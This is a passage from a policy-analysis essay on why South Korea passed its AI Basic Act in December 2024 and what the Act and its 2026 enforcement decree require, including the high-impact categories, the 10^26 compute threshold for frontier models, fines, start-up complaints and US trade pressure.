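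No opposition bill among the first eleven provided for an institute, but nobody seems to have opposed one. Even the rights groups supported it, though they distrusted most of the bodies the bills would create. They objected to clauses that legally recognised an association for promoting AI and private ethics committees, because they feared these would become lobbying organisations for companies.

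### The September hearing

The Assembly's science committee held its first public hearing on the bills on 24 September. One of the experts was Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research and later science minister. According to The Korea Times, he proposed that the Assembly set a minimal set of standards first and amend the law as public discussion continued.

There is a reasonable case for passing an imperfect law. It gives companies definitions to work with, and legislators can correct it once they have seen what goes wrong. Without a law, each ministry was pursuing its own AI policy, and companies had trouble knowing what to follow. Kyoungjin Choi, the law professor who later praised the two parties' cooperation, similarly wanted the Act to contain only principles that applied to every sector, with separate rules for each field. Many other participants also favoured a short law with essential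 provisions, and some warned that further delay would damage the country's competitiveness.

Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large civic group, replied that an AI law would work only if it included effective and appropriate means of enforcement. Civic groups also feared that a law written mainly to promote industry would neglect harms such as deepfakes.

The exchange is the first clear sign in 2024 of what a domestic champion wanted. Bae spoke seven weeks before the parties made their deal, and he wanted a law, though a light one. That is better evidence for the champions explanation than the praise companies gave after the bill had cleared its committees. But the committee had invited him as an expert to discuss what kind of law to pass, and by then both parties agreed there should be one. His testimony shows that LG's research chief did not try to stop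 the law, but not that LG had asked for it or that Naver and Samsung agreed with him.

Civil society groups published a detailed criticism of Jeong's bill on 1 July. Later that month, an alliance of 14 groups planned to submit its own draft because it thought the government and the major parties were ignoring calls to protect people affected by AI (Yoo, 2024, *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill*).

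The four groups raised enforcement again in their October opinion. Apart from Kwon's ban, the bills had almost no penalties for companies that broke the rules, and none for those that neglected their duties for high-risk AI. The science ministry answered that penalties required a social consensus. The groups asked whether the other provisions did not require one too. They conceded that it would be hard to punish breaches of such vague duties, and concluded that lawmakers should make the duties more specific. They saw no need to hurry to pass a law that would have so little effect.

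They also identified a gap that minimal standards would leave. Most bills protected the "user", meaning whoever received an AI product or service. If a welfare office uses software to decide who gets benefits, the office might count as the user, leaving the applicant with no rights under the law. A suspect whom the police profile with AI may not know that the system exists. Bae's approach is defensible, but it would leave such cases to later amendments, and the people affected would bear the risk until then.

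The groups' examples of harm were again mostly domestic and concrete. They cited a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing an AI service, and an industrial robot that crushed a worker to death after misidentifying him as a box. Neither case involved frontier models. The groups were arguing for rules on high-impact AI, and for stricter ones than the Assembly was considering.

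### "Top three" and the National AI Committee

On 26 September, two days after the hearing, the government launched the National AI Committee, with Yoon as chair. The same day, it published the strategy that combined the "top three" goal with the AI law and the safety institute.

The frontier-ambitions explanation predicts this pairing of safety measures and industrial goals in one official package. The Ministry of Science and ICT had also budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025, according to the four groups, who saw this as proof that industry hardly needed another law to support it. When the Act passed, the ministry said it would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments by business and government. In the same statement, the minister promised to build national AI computing infrastructure as soon as possible.

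But the September package came too late to be the source of the safety provisions. Jeong's bill had contained both the compute duty and the institute since June, and several opposition bills already provided for a national committee. The government had already aimed for the top three in its April plan, so the same ambition might have produced the June bill, but the plan included neither the compute duty nor the institute. The evidence is consistent with a government that wanted to lead in AI and was willing to add safety measures to that effort, but it does not show that the ambition led anyone to propose them.

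The committee may have mattered more for timing. Of the first eleven bills, five put a national AI committee under the president, five put one under the prime minister and one had none. Yoon launched a presidential committee without waiting for the Assembly to choose. In the autumn the government therefore had a new committee without its own statute and a safety institute due to open in November, which gave officials a practical reason to want the law soon. The summit contributed to this reason through the institute, but the committee's origins were mainly industrial.

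National ambition also explains the Act's broad support better than diplomacy does. The summit was Yoon's project, but politicians of every party could want South Korea to be a leading AI country. Most of the bills from both sides included support for research, data and companies, so their sponsors had something to show voters even if the merged bill left out their stricter proposals.

### From the party deal to the Judiciary Committee

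At the hearing, Choi Min-hee, the opposition lawmaker who chaired the science committee, had called for a single bill. On 13 November the parties' policy chiefs agreed to pass one, and the subcommittee approved the merged text eight days later. Eight days is very little time to reconcile nineteen bills, so staff had presumably been working on a draft before the deal.

The subcommittee that approved the AI bill also approved the repeal of a 2014 law limiting the subsidies mobile operators could pay on new phones. Voters disliked that law, both parties wanted to abolish it, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung had called for its repeal. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'* treats the two measures as products of the same cooperation between the parties. Both went through the Judiciary Committee on the same day in December. The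 AI law may have passed when it did partly because the two parties were looking for things they could agree on that autumn, a possibility that none of the four explanations covers.

The full science committee approved the bill on 26 November. The bill then went to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills from other committees before the final vote. That committee met on 17 December, two weeks after Yoon had declared martial law and three days after the Assembly had impeached him. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports several objections, including one that came directly from the crisis.

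Kim Yong-min, an opposition lawmaker, questioned the exemption for AI used in defence or national security. The bill let a presidential decree define what counted, and he argued that this could exclude almost everything. He said someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection", and asked whether the exemption might cover AI used for that purpose. He suggested treating defence AI as high-impact instead. Science minister Yoo Sang-im answered that this was a basic law and that the Assembly could pass a separate one for defence.

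Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to the ministry's new power to investigate suspected violations, complaining that the committee had added it to the merged bill when the original bills did not contain it. If he was right, the bill's enforcement provisions became stricter during the final negotiations. The Act also included modest fines, which the first eleven bills had lacked. Domestic politics is the most likely source of both changes, since civic groups had been asking for enforcement all year and the opposition had a majority on the committee.

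The last dispute was between ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, head of the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a clause requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun, another opposition lawmaker, called this unacceptable because the bill already gave way to special provisions in other laws. Yoo said that the acting president, Han Duck-soo, had settled the question that morning, and that Jeong had not followed the proper hierarchy. The committee approved the bill without the clause.

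Yoo and Kim Hyun both defended the text by pointing to other laws, present or future. Bae and Choi had recommended this approach in September. It made the bill much easier to pass, because nobody had to settle the arguments over defence or copyright yet.

### Voting under an impeached president

The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1. The ruling party held 108 of the 300 seats, so at least 152 of the votes in favour came from other members. The opposition could easily have defeated or postponed the bill.

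The opposition had stopped cooperating with the government on many other matters. In June, the week Jeong filed his AI bill, opposition members of the Judiciary Committee approved a special prosecutor for a politically charged case without the ruling party, as Shin & Kim noted. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon, which suspended his powers. It impeached Han, his stand-in, on 27 December, the day after it passed the AI Act. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

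The AI bill avoided this conflict for several reasons. The parties had reached a deal and the science committee had voted before martial law was declared. Opposition lawmakers had written most of the nineteen bills, so the law was partly theirs. Companies wanted certainty, and passing the bill let the opposition show that the Assembly still worked while the presidency did not. The text also left its hardest questions to decrees and later laws.

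Opposition support for the Act held after 3 December, when it should have collapsed if lawmakers had backed the Act mainly to honour Yoon's promises abroad or to share in his prestige. This is strong evidence that the president's diplomacy did not get the law through its final votes. The summit could still have led the ruling party to include the institute and the compute duty in its June bill, when Yoon was in full control of his government. By December both provisions were in a text the two parties had negotiated, and their inclusion no longer depended on him.

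The compute duty seems to have caused little argument before the bill passed. The Asia Business Daily's account of the Judiciary Committee covers defence, investigations and copyright, but no objection to Article 32. Companies had little reason to fight the duty before its threshold was set, or voters worried about deepfakes or hiring software to notice it. The 260 votes are therefore good evidence that lawmakers wanted an AI law, but very weak evidence that many worried about frontier models.

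## January 2025 to January 2026: what the Act and its decree require

The government promulgated the AI Basic Act on 21 January 2025, and the science ministry then had a year to write the Enforcement Decree. Lawmakers had left much of the Act for the decree to settle, including the compute threshold. The ministry released a first draft on 8 September 2025, after more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, academics, civic groups and other ministries, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A revised draft followed on 12 November, and the final decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The ministry also published guidelines, which contain most of the practical detail but are not legally binding.

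### Counting the articles

The Act's purpose, in CSET's translation of Article 1, is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official list of articles roughly shows how much of the law serves each aim. These are the numbers after the January 2026 amendment.

| Part of the Act | Articles | Share |
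|---|---|---|
| Purpose, definitions and scope | 5 | 11% |
| National plan, presidential council, policy centre, safety institute | 7 | 15% |
| Promotion of AI technology and industry | 17 | 37% |
| Ethics principles and support for trustworthy AI | 4 | 9% |
| Duties on companies (Articles 31 to 36) | 6 | 13% |
| Funding, surveys, investigations and penalties | 7 | 15% |

Of the Act's 46 articles, 40 (87%) place no duty on companies, but the chapter that promotes industry makes up little more than a third of the Act. Lawmakers who say the Act is 80 to 90% promotion seem to be counting everything that is not a duty. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, describes the Act in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) as the first to combine a national strategy, an industrial policy and a set of regulations in one statute, which fits the count better than the lawmakers' description. ITIF likes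 the combination but thinks the "blunt regulatory mandates" could spoil it. Yang sees the Act as a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards industry.

The amendment shifted the balance slightly further toward promotion before the Act took effect. It added three articles, all in the promotion chapter and none imposing duties. One helps pay for the use of AI products, and the other two concern research institutes. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment also widened the mandate of the presidential council and added a definition of training data.

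### Article 12 and the safety institute

The Act covers the institute in its chapter on government bodies, alongside the presidential council and a planned AI policy centre. Lee summarises the institute's job as researching and analysing risks related to AI safety and cooperating with others on them. Cooley's summary also includes developing standards. The decree adds details on how the institute operates.

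The powers over companies went to the science minister instead. Frontier developers report to the minister, and the ministry investigates companies and orders them to change what they do. Article 39 lets the minister delegate authority and entrust tasks to others, so the institute could do some of this work on the ministry's behalf. But the institute appears to have no legal right to examine a company's model.

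The institute predates this article, so the article doesn't help explain why the government founded it, but does show that the Assembly was content with the body Yoon had announced.

### What counts as high-impact AI

Article 2(4) names ten fields and lets the government add others by decree. Most entries are defined by reference to an existing statute, such as the Energy Act or the Medical Devices Act, sometimes narrowly. The entry on biometric data covers criminal investigations and arrests, so it does not apply to a shop that recognises customers' faces. The entry on pupils covers early childhood, primary and secondary education but not universities. The entry on hiring and lending is much broader. It covers any judgment or evaluation that significantly affects a person's rights and obligations, and gives hiring and loans only as examples, so it could plausibly include decisions about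 insurance or tenancies.

According to Andrew Eichen's 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, the guidelines set a two-step test. A company first asks whether it uses the AI in a listed field and, if so, whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Under the decree, it must consider how severe and frequent the risks are, among other things. Article 33 requires the company to make this assessment before it offers the product. A company in doubt can ask the ministry, which has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30, but the answer would not bind a court.

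Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants. Lending is on the list, so the system meets the first step of the test. The second step depends largely on how the bank's staff use the score. If a loan officer with real authority reviews the output and makes the final decision, the guidelines generally treat the system as not high-impact. If the officer approves whatever the model recommends, the system probably is high-impact. Human review doesn't count in every field. For medical devices, the answer depends on how another law classifies the product.

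This makes some sense, because a person who really decides can catch a model's mistakes. But the company judges the quality of its own review first, and people who see a computer's recommendations all day tend to follow them. A company that adds a reviewer may also escape the other duties, including the duty to explain results, even though an explanation would still be useful to a rejected applicant.

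The ministry reads the category more narrowly still. Two days before the Act took effect, officials told reporters that high-impact AI meant fully automated systems in critical sectors, and that no service in South Korea currently qualified, according to The Korea Herald. They mentioned cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over (level 4 and above) as a future candidate. In the government's view, then, the rules that lawmakers had argued about since 2021 applied to nobody on the first day. Lee reports that critics still found the definition unclear even with the decree. The ministry's answer may be part of the reason, since few people reading the list of fields in Article 2 would guess that it covered no existing hospital, lender or recruiter.

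### What operators of high-impact AI owe

Article 34 requires a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of all this. The Act distinguishes developers, who build and supply AI, from deployers, who use that AI in their own products or services. The guidelines divide these duties between them.

In the bank's case, the developer would document how the model works and what data it learned from, analyse the risks that arose in design and training, and build in a way for people to stop it. The bank would look for risks in its own use of the model and set up procedures for explaining results, handling objections and compensating people for harm. It would have to publish the main points of these plans on its website, leaving out trade secrets, along with the name of whoever supervises the system. Both companies would keep their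 records for five years. If the developer has done the required work and the bank has not materially changed the model, the bank can adopt the developer's measures for the first three duties, but it must still arrange supervision and keep records itself.

Under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a developer, even if it trained no model itself, and takes on both sets of duties. But a company that already takes equivalent measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, has also met its duties under this Act.

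Article 35 covers impact assessments, in which a company identifies whose fundamental rights its system might affect and how. The decree lists the contents of an assessment fairly thoroughly, from the groups affected (such as job seekers or patients) to plans for preventing harm and remedying any loss. Companies only have to make an effort to do an assessment, but they have a commercial incentive because public agencies must give priority to products that have had one.

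This part of the Act also comes closest to addressing the civic groups' worry about people who are affected by AI but are not its "users". Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that users have no duties under the Act, so an employer that only buys hiring software may have no duties to a job applicant. An impact assessment would have to consider that applicant, but nobody can be fined for skipping the assessment.

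### Notices, labels and foreign companies

The most widely applicable duties are in Article 31. A company must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, unless this is obvious, and must label what generative AI produces. For ordinary content, a machine-readable mark such as a watermark is enough if the user also gets one readable notice. Deepfakes, which the rules define as sounds, images or videos that are hard to tell from reality, always need a perceptible label. A generated video must show a logo throughout, though artistic works can use something less intrusive. These duties fall on the company that serves the user, not on the model's developer.

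Article 36 requires a foreign company without a Korean address to appoint a representative in South Korea if its revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or it had more than a million Korean users a day. The representative deals with the ministry on the company's behalf, including on reports about very large models. AI that serves only defence or national security is exempt from the whole Act.

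### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 lets the ministry investigate suspected violations and issue corrective orders. The consequences of a breach depend on the duty involved, as Shin & Kim's summary shows.

| Duty | First formal consequence of a breach |
|---|---|
| Telling users in advance about AI (Article 31) | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Labelling AI-generated content (Article 31) | Corrective order |
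| Safety and trust measures for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Corrective order |
| Appointing a domestic representative (Article 36) | Fine of up to 30 million won |

Ignoring a corrective order can also bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). For a foreign company that just meets the revenue threshold for needing a representative, that is 0.003% of annual revenue. Lee compares it with the EU's maximum of €35 million, which is roughly two thousand times as much. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the EU reserves its highest fines for banned uses of AI and South Korea bans none. Even so, a large company could treat the Korean fine as a minor expense.

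The orders themselves could hurt a company with a million daily users much more. According to Cooley, the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. For now, the ministry is holding this power mostly in reserve. It put off fines for at least a year and plans to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

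### The frontier duty

Article 32 keeps the requirements in Jeong Jeom-sig's bill to manage risks and respond to safety incidents. Developers whose systems exceed the compute threshold must then submit the results to the science minister. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists this step alongside the EU's transparency rules.

Eichen reports that, under the guidelines, developers should look for risks through research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should update their documents every quarter. Risk assessors should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. Developers have three months to submit their first documents after finding that a system is covered, and one month to report a change that makes it riskier.

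A developer must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, then submit a second report within seven days and a final one within fifteen. The guidelines' examples of incidents include loss of control over a system, a common fear in the international debate on frontier AI. They also include leaks of personal information and harmful or illegal outputs, which were the Korean complaints about iLuda. The guidelines thus applied a duty that probably came from abroad to familiar domestic concerns.

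The frontier duty falls on the developer that trained the model, so a Korean start-up that builds an app on a foreign frontier model is not normally subject to it. The start-up might be if it changes the system substantially, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that alters its risks or by combining it with high-impact AI. Shin & Kim mention no separate fine for breaching the duty. An offender would apparently receive a corrective order first and be fined only for disobeying it.

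### Three conditions in the decree

In Article 32 the only test is compute. The decree adds two more, and a system owes the duty only if it meets all three:

1. Its cumulative training compute is at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The second condition keeps the group small as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> alone might cover a handful of models one year and dozens a few years later, many of them unremarkable. Under the decree, models drop out of the group as the technology advances. That saves paperwork, but it isn't obvious why a developer's safety duties for a model that could do serious harm should end because a better model has appeared. People may keep using the old model for years, and its developer may have lost interest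 in it.

The third condition concerns what a model can do, a question ministers had discussed at the Seoul summit. But it can only remove models from the group, so a small model stays outside however dangerous it is. The condition is also somewhat circular, because a developer has to judge whether its system poses broad and serious risks to find out whether it must assess the system's risks.

The Ministry of Science and ICT intended the test to be narrow. In its press release for the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating" and kept requirements to the minimum necessary. The draft already allowed further criteria, based on technology and risk, for systems that passed the compute threshold.

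### European and American numbers

The ministry gave two reasons for choosing 10<sup>26</sup>: regulatory trends abroad, citing the American standard, and progress in AI technology. It also noted that the EU uses 10<sup>25</sup> and California 10<sup>26</sup>, so officials knew of the lower threshold when they chose the higher one.

| Rule | Training compute | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
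| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | The law presumes systemic risk, and the provider can try to rebut this |
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer reports safety tests and security measures to the government |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | The developer has transparency duties, with more for companies with large revenues |
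| South Korea's decree | At least 10<sup>26</sup> | The safety duty applies if the other two conditions also hold |

The European and Korean compute thresholds differ tenfold, but the difference in their legal effect matters more. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold has the duties unless it can successfully argue that they shouldn't apply, and the European Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it considers the model equally risky. In South Korea, a model must exceed the threshold to be covered, but exceeding it isn't enough by itself. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), a survey of frontier rules, notes that some American states also consider the size of the company, which is another way to spare small developers. The Korean test doesn't consider company size.

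On 20 January 2025, one day before South Korea promulgated its Act, President Trump revoked the executive order that had set the American federal standard. When the first Korean draft set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> in early September, no American rule with this number was in force. The ministry was following a number familiar from the revoked order and from state bills. California's governor signed that state's law on 29 September, three weeks after the first draft, and this gave the ministry a better precedent by the time of the November draft.

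South Korea was the first country to impose legal safety duties on frontier AI. Officials told The Korea Herald that the duties were a world first, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's.

### How far Korean models are from the threshold

The rule of thumb that placed HyperCLOVA far below the threshold also works for newer models:

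compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula needs the number of active parameters. Take a model with 30 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

That is 1.8% of the Korean threshold. The developer could repeat the whole training run 55 times and still not reach it.

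LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, is a real example. Its technical report gives 32 billion parameters, all of them active, for the largest version, and 14 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is about one thirty-seventh of the threshold. To reach it, LG would have needed either a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters trained on the same amount of data, or about 520 trillion tokens of data for the same model. The formula leaves out some of the computation that follows the main training run, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Even if that had doubled the total, EXAONE 4.0 would have reached only about a twentieth of the decree's threshold.

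It would not have reached the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> either. At 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, it used a little over a quarter of that.

### The claim that no model qualified

At the same briefing in January 2026, officials said they believed no existing model, in South Korea or elsewhere, met the criteria for the frontier duty. This is easy to believe of Korean models but surprising for foreign ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind well-known models, puts xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, at several times 10<sup>26</sup>.

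These are estimates, since xAI has not published a total, but they are plausible. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster with at least 100,000 chips, which would perform more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month even at 40% of their full speed.

The ministry could still be right if the Grok models failed one of the other conditions. By January 2026 Grok 3 was almost a year old, and officials could reasonably have decided that it was no longer state of the art. But that can't be true of every model, because some models are always the most advanced. For none to qualify, either the leading models that month were all below 10<sup>26</sup>, or the ministry judged that none of them could have broad and serious effects on life, safety or rights. The first is doubtful, given what xAI had achieved a year earlier. The second would be odd, because the government had co-chaired a summit on the severe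 risks of such models.

The ministry may also have counted only confirmed figures. Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, and without a figure, officials may have preferred not to say that anyone had crossed the threshold. If so, the ministry's claim reflects the information it had more than the models themselves. The decree relies on developers to determine whether they are covered, and officials would find it hard to contradict a developer that keeps its compute secret.

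The EU's number would have had a very different effect. By mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than thirty models above 10<sup>25</sup>.

Together, the claim and the officials' view of high-impact AI meant that two of the Act's three sets of duties applied to no known service when the law took effect. Only the rules on notices and labels clearly applied to existing services. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that the Act "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

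### Who gains from the higher number

No Korean company is subject to the frontier duty, which is what we would expect if the domestic-champions explanation were right. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister who issued the draft decree, ran LG AI Research until 2025, which makes it harder to believe that nobody considered the effect on Korean models.

But the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would also have spared EXAONE 4.0. If the aim was only to protect models that Korean companies had already built, that threshold would probably have been enough, and it would have been easier to defend abroad as a serious rule. The higher threshold immediately benefited the developers, mainly American, that had already passed 10<sup>25</sup>. This fits an explanation based on American pressure at least as well as one based on Naver and LG.

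Korean companies do gain room to grow. LG can increase its training compute about 37-fold before it faces the duty, compared with less than fourfold under the European threshold. A government that wanted national frontier models would value that room, and Bae presented the decree as a cornerstone of South Korea's place among the world's top three AI powers. Imitation is also a good explanation. The ministry's published reasons for the threshold are foreign rules and general progress in AI, with no calculation for any Korean model, as one would expect if it had copied the number from abroad.

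The content of these rules explains little about why the Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. Companies could not yet know the threshold or that two more conditions would follow, so unless the ministry had privately promised a high threshold, they can't have accepted the law because of one. They may have trusted the ministry to be lenient on the details because it promotes their industry, but they had as much reason to trust it in 2023, when the earlier bill was stuck. Records of the 70 rounds of consultation might show whether Naver, LG or an American company asked for 10<sup>26</sup>, but that would help explain only the September 2025 decision, not the vote nine months earlier.

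## 2025: domestic industry, a new government and United States trade pressure

The government promulgated the AI Basic Act a year before it took effect, which gave anyone who wanted to stop or change it time to try. Their attempts are evidence about why the Act was passed. If large Korean companies or a foreign government had wanted the law in 2024, they would presumably have defended it in 2025, or at least left it alone. This evidence is imperfect, because interests can change within a year, and both South Korea and the United States got a new president in 2025.

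### Start-ups and large companies

Start-ups complained most openly. Startup Alliance published a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect. Only 2% had a plan for complying. About half did not know the details of the law, and most of the others knew about it but had not done enough to prepare, according to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*.

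When Startup Alliance asked start-ups which provision would restrict them most, 27.7% named safety certification, 23.8% disclosure of training data, 17.8% the rules on high-risk AI and 15.8% labelling. The Act encourages certification without requiring it, and lawmakers had refused in December 2024 to add a general duty to disclose training data. So about half the start-ups named measures that the Act requires little or not at all. The survey is therefore a poor measure of the Act's burden, but it supports the start-ups' main complaint that the rules were unclear.

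Lighter regulation was not clearly the start-ups' top priority, either. In September, 101 AI start-ups (quite possibly the same ones) ranked the new government's AI policies for Startup Alliance's *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향* (2025). Infrastructure such as computing was the top choice for 22.8%, regulatory reform for 20.8%, and investment and finance for 18.8%. Only 2 of the 17 youngest companies put regulatory reform first, compared with 8 of the 27 that had raised between 5 and 20 billion won. These groups are small, but it makes sense that unclear rules would worry a company more once it has a product to sell.

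Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small company's resources. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a start-up employee who could do almost nothing else while he worked through 420 pages of rules and guidelines. He thought his company was fairly lucky, because it had someone to give the job to. LG and Naver had to follow the same rules, but they already employed people to deal with AI ethics and safety. That is a reason for large companies to tolerate a law that start-ups resent, but it is not evidence that the large companies asked for the law.

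Startup Alliance wanted changes to the Enforcement Decree, including concrete criteria for high-impact AI and labelling rules that varied with the medium and the risk. It also wanted the ministry to base the compute standard on the "AI model", probably so that the frontier duty would fall on whoever trained a model and not on companies that build services on it. The final guidelines mostly do this.

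The labelling rules also became more flexible. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, advice from the US Commerce Department to exporters, says the guidelines let a chatbot or game use pop-ups or logos for content that stays within the service, but expect clearer labels on content that people can download or share. The start-ups may have won these changes, or the ministry may have planned them anyway, and only dated drafts and submissions could show which.

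On 6 January 2026, about two weeks before the AI Basic Act took effect, start-ups met Hwang Jeonga, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, at the National Assembly. They complained again that the law was too vague to plan around, The Asia Business Daily reported. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) quotes Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, who spoke of resentment among founders and asked, "why do we have to be the first to do this?"

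### The complaint that the Act protects too little

Rights groups thought the Act protected people too little. In October 2024 they had asked for penalties, more specific duties, and rights for people who are affected by AI but never use it. The Act as passed includes a few modest fines and no bans.

The Act is more ambiguous about people affected by AI. According to ITIF's summary, it distinguishes a "user", who receives an AI product, from an "affected person", whose life, safety or basic rights the product significantly affects. So lawmakers had considered people such as job applicants and welfare claimants, but an employer that only buys hiring software may still have no duties to applicants under the Act.

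Both start-ups and rights groups complained about the Act, but the outcome favored the start-ups. They got slower enforcement and a sympathetic president, while the rights groups had been asking for more enforcement. If public anger about AI harms had been the main force behind the Act, the people who voiced it would probably have done better once the ministry filled in the details.

### American trade pressure

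President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI in January 2025 and soon turned to other countries' digital rules. That spring the US Trade Representative listed 21 Korean trade barriers, including digital regulation and drug-price controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US USTR Points Out 21 Korean Non-Tariff Barriers*. In April ITIF (2025) advised South Korea to align with American standards on data and digital regulation. It cited a bill in Congress that would authorise trade restrictions if Korean competition rules discriminated against American technology firms.

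The pressure grew over the following year. In August Trump threatened to retaliate against countries that imposed new digital rules on American companies, the same day he received President Lee Jae-myung at the White House. KEI, a Washington institute that studies the Korean economy, writes that many took this as a warning to Seoul. It adds that Lee's government declined to accept American wording that opposed pending Korean bills on large technology firms.

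By late January 2026, Trump was threatening to raise tariffs on Korean exports to 25%, and ministers from the two countries met on 30 January without resolving the dispute, according to CSIS's *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*. ITIF's *Congress Flags Korea's Discriminatory Digital Policies* reports that fifty members of Congress later wrote to the Korean ambassador demanding an end to what they considered attacks on American companies.

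Much of this dispute concerned competition rules for large online platforms, and AI safety duties were at most a side issue. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that the Trade Representative added a section on AI to the Korean chapter of its 2026 report, objecting to the science ministry's decision in May 2025 to limit bids for supplying GPUs (the chips used to train AI models). That decision was part of Korea's promotion of AI. The same newspaper's *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that a ministry official confirmed that only Korean companies could bid and said there had been special circumstances.

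American companies also had many complaints about other markets. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025), a business group's submission to the Trade Representative, gives South Korea about four pages and the European Union about sixteen. Mok reports that foreign firms such as Google and OpenAI complained about the AI Basic Act's effect on innovation and the uncertainty of complying with it. Yet the International Trade Administration tells exporters that the Act is flexible and less prescriptive than European law, and that South Korea remains an attractive market. The US government was probably not determined to get the Act repealed, since it described the Act so calmly.

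American policy on the Korean AI Safety Institute changed much less. In 2023 and 2024, Britain had promoted its own institute as a model, and the United States had chaired the international network that South Korea joined. In October 2025, the Trump administration signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Seoul. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that under the deal the Korean institute would work with CAISI, the renamed American institute, to align global standards.

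But the purpose of the cooperation had changed. In 2024 the two countries had discussed severe risks from frontier AI. *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (White House, 2025) instead describes aligning regulatory approaches and speeding up research. New Kerala quotes promises to cooperate on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to promote exports of trusted AI technology. The deal is not legally binding (McKenzie, *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, 2025).

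Foreign pressure is therefore a poor explanation on its own, because it encouraged the institute but later discouraged regulation. In 2024 Britain and the United States encouraged an institute, but neither is known to have asked for a law. In 2025 the United States opposed digital regulation but still wanted the institute as a partner. American pressure might explain why the ministry made the rules mild, but it cannot explain why the rules existed. They took effect on schedule during a tariff dispute.

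### ITIF's case against the compute threshold

The most detailed American criticism of the Act came from ITIF in September 2025, the same month the ministry released its first draft decree. ITIF wanted the Assembly to drop the compute threshold in Article 32, because training compute does not reliably predict a system's risk. It proposed basing oversight on how AI behaves in practice, with the safety institute testing systems after companies deploy them in high-impact fields, monitoring failures and publishing the results.

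ITIF is right that compute is a rough guide, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Testing after deployment would come too late if a model could help someone build a weapon. But such testing is a good way to find problems like a hiring tool that rejects women, where a compute threshold is unnecessary.

The proposal would also have made the institute more powerful. The Act gives the institute no clear right to examine a company's model, so in this respect an American critic of regulation was asking for more oversight than the Korean government had provided.

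ITIF asked for many other changes, and the ministry and the Assembly adopted few of them.

| What ITIF wanted | What happened by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No compute threshold | The threshold stayed, and the decree added two further conditions |
| Voluntary standards in place of compulsory notices and labels | The duties stayed, with some flexibility |
| No special duty on foreign firms to appoint a representative | The duty stayed |
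| No power for the presidential council to direct regulatory changes | An amendment widened the council's mandate |
| Warnings before fines during a transition period | The ministry deferred fines for at least a year |

The grace period is the clearest match, but Korean companies had reason to want one too, so it is weak evidence of ITIF's influence. The requests that only an American group was likely to make, such as equal treatment for foreign firms, mostly failed.

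### Ministers from LG and Naver

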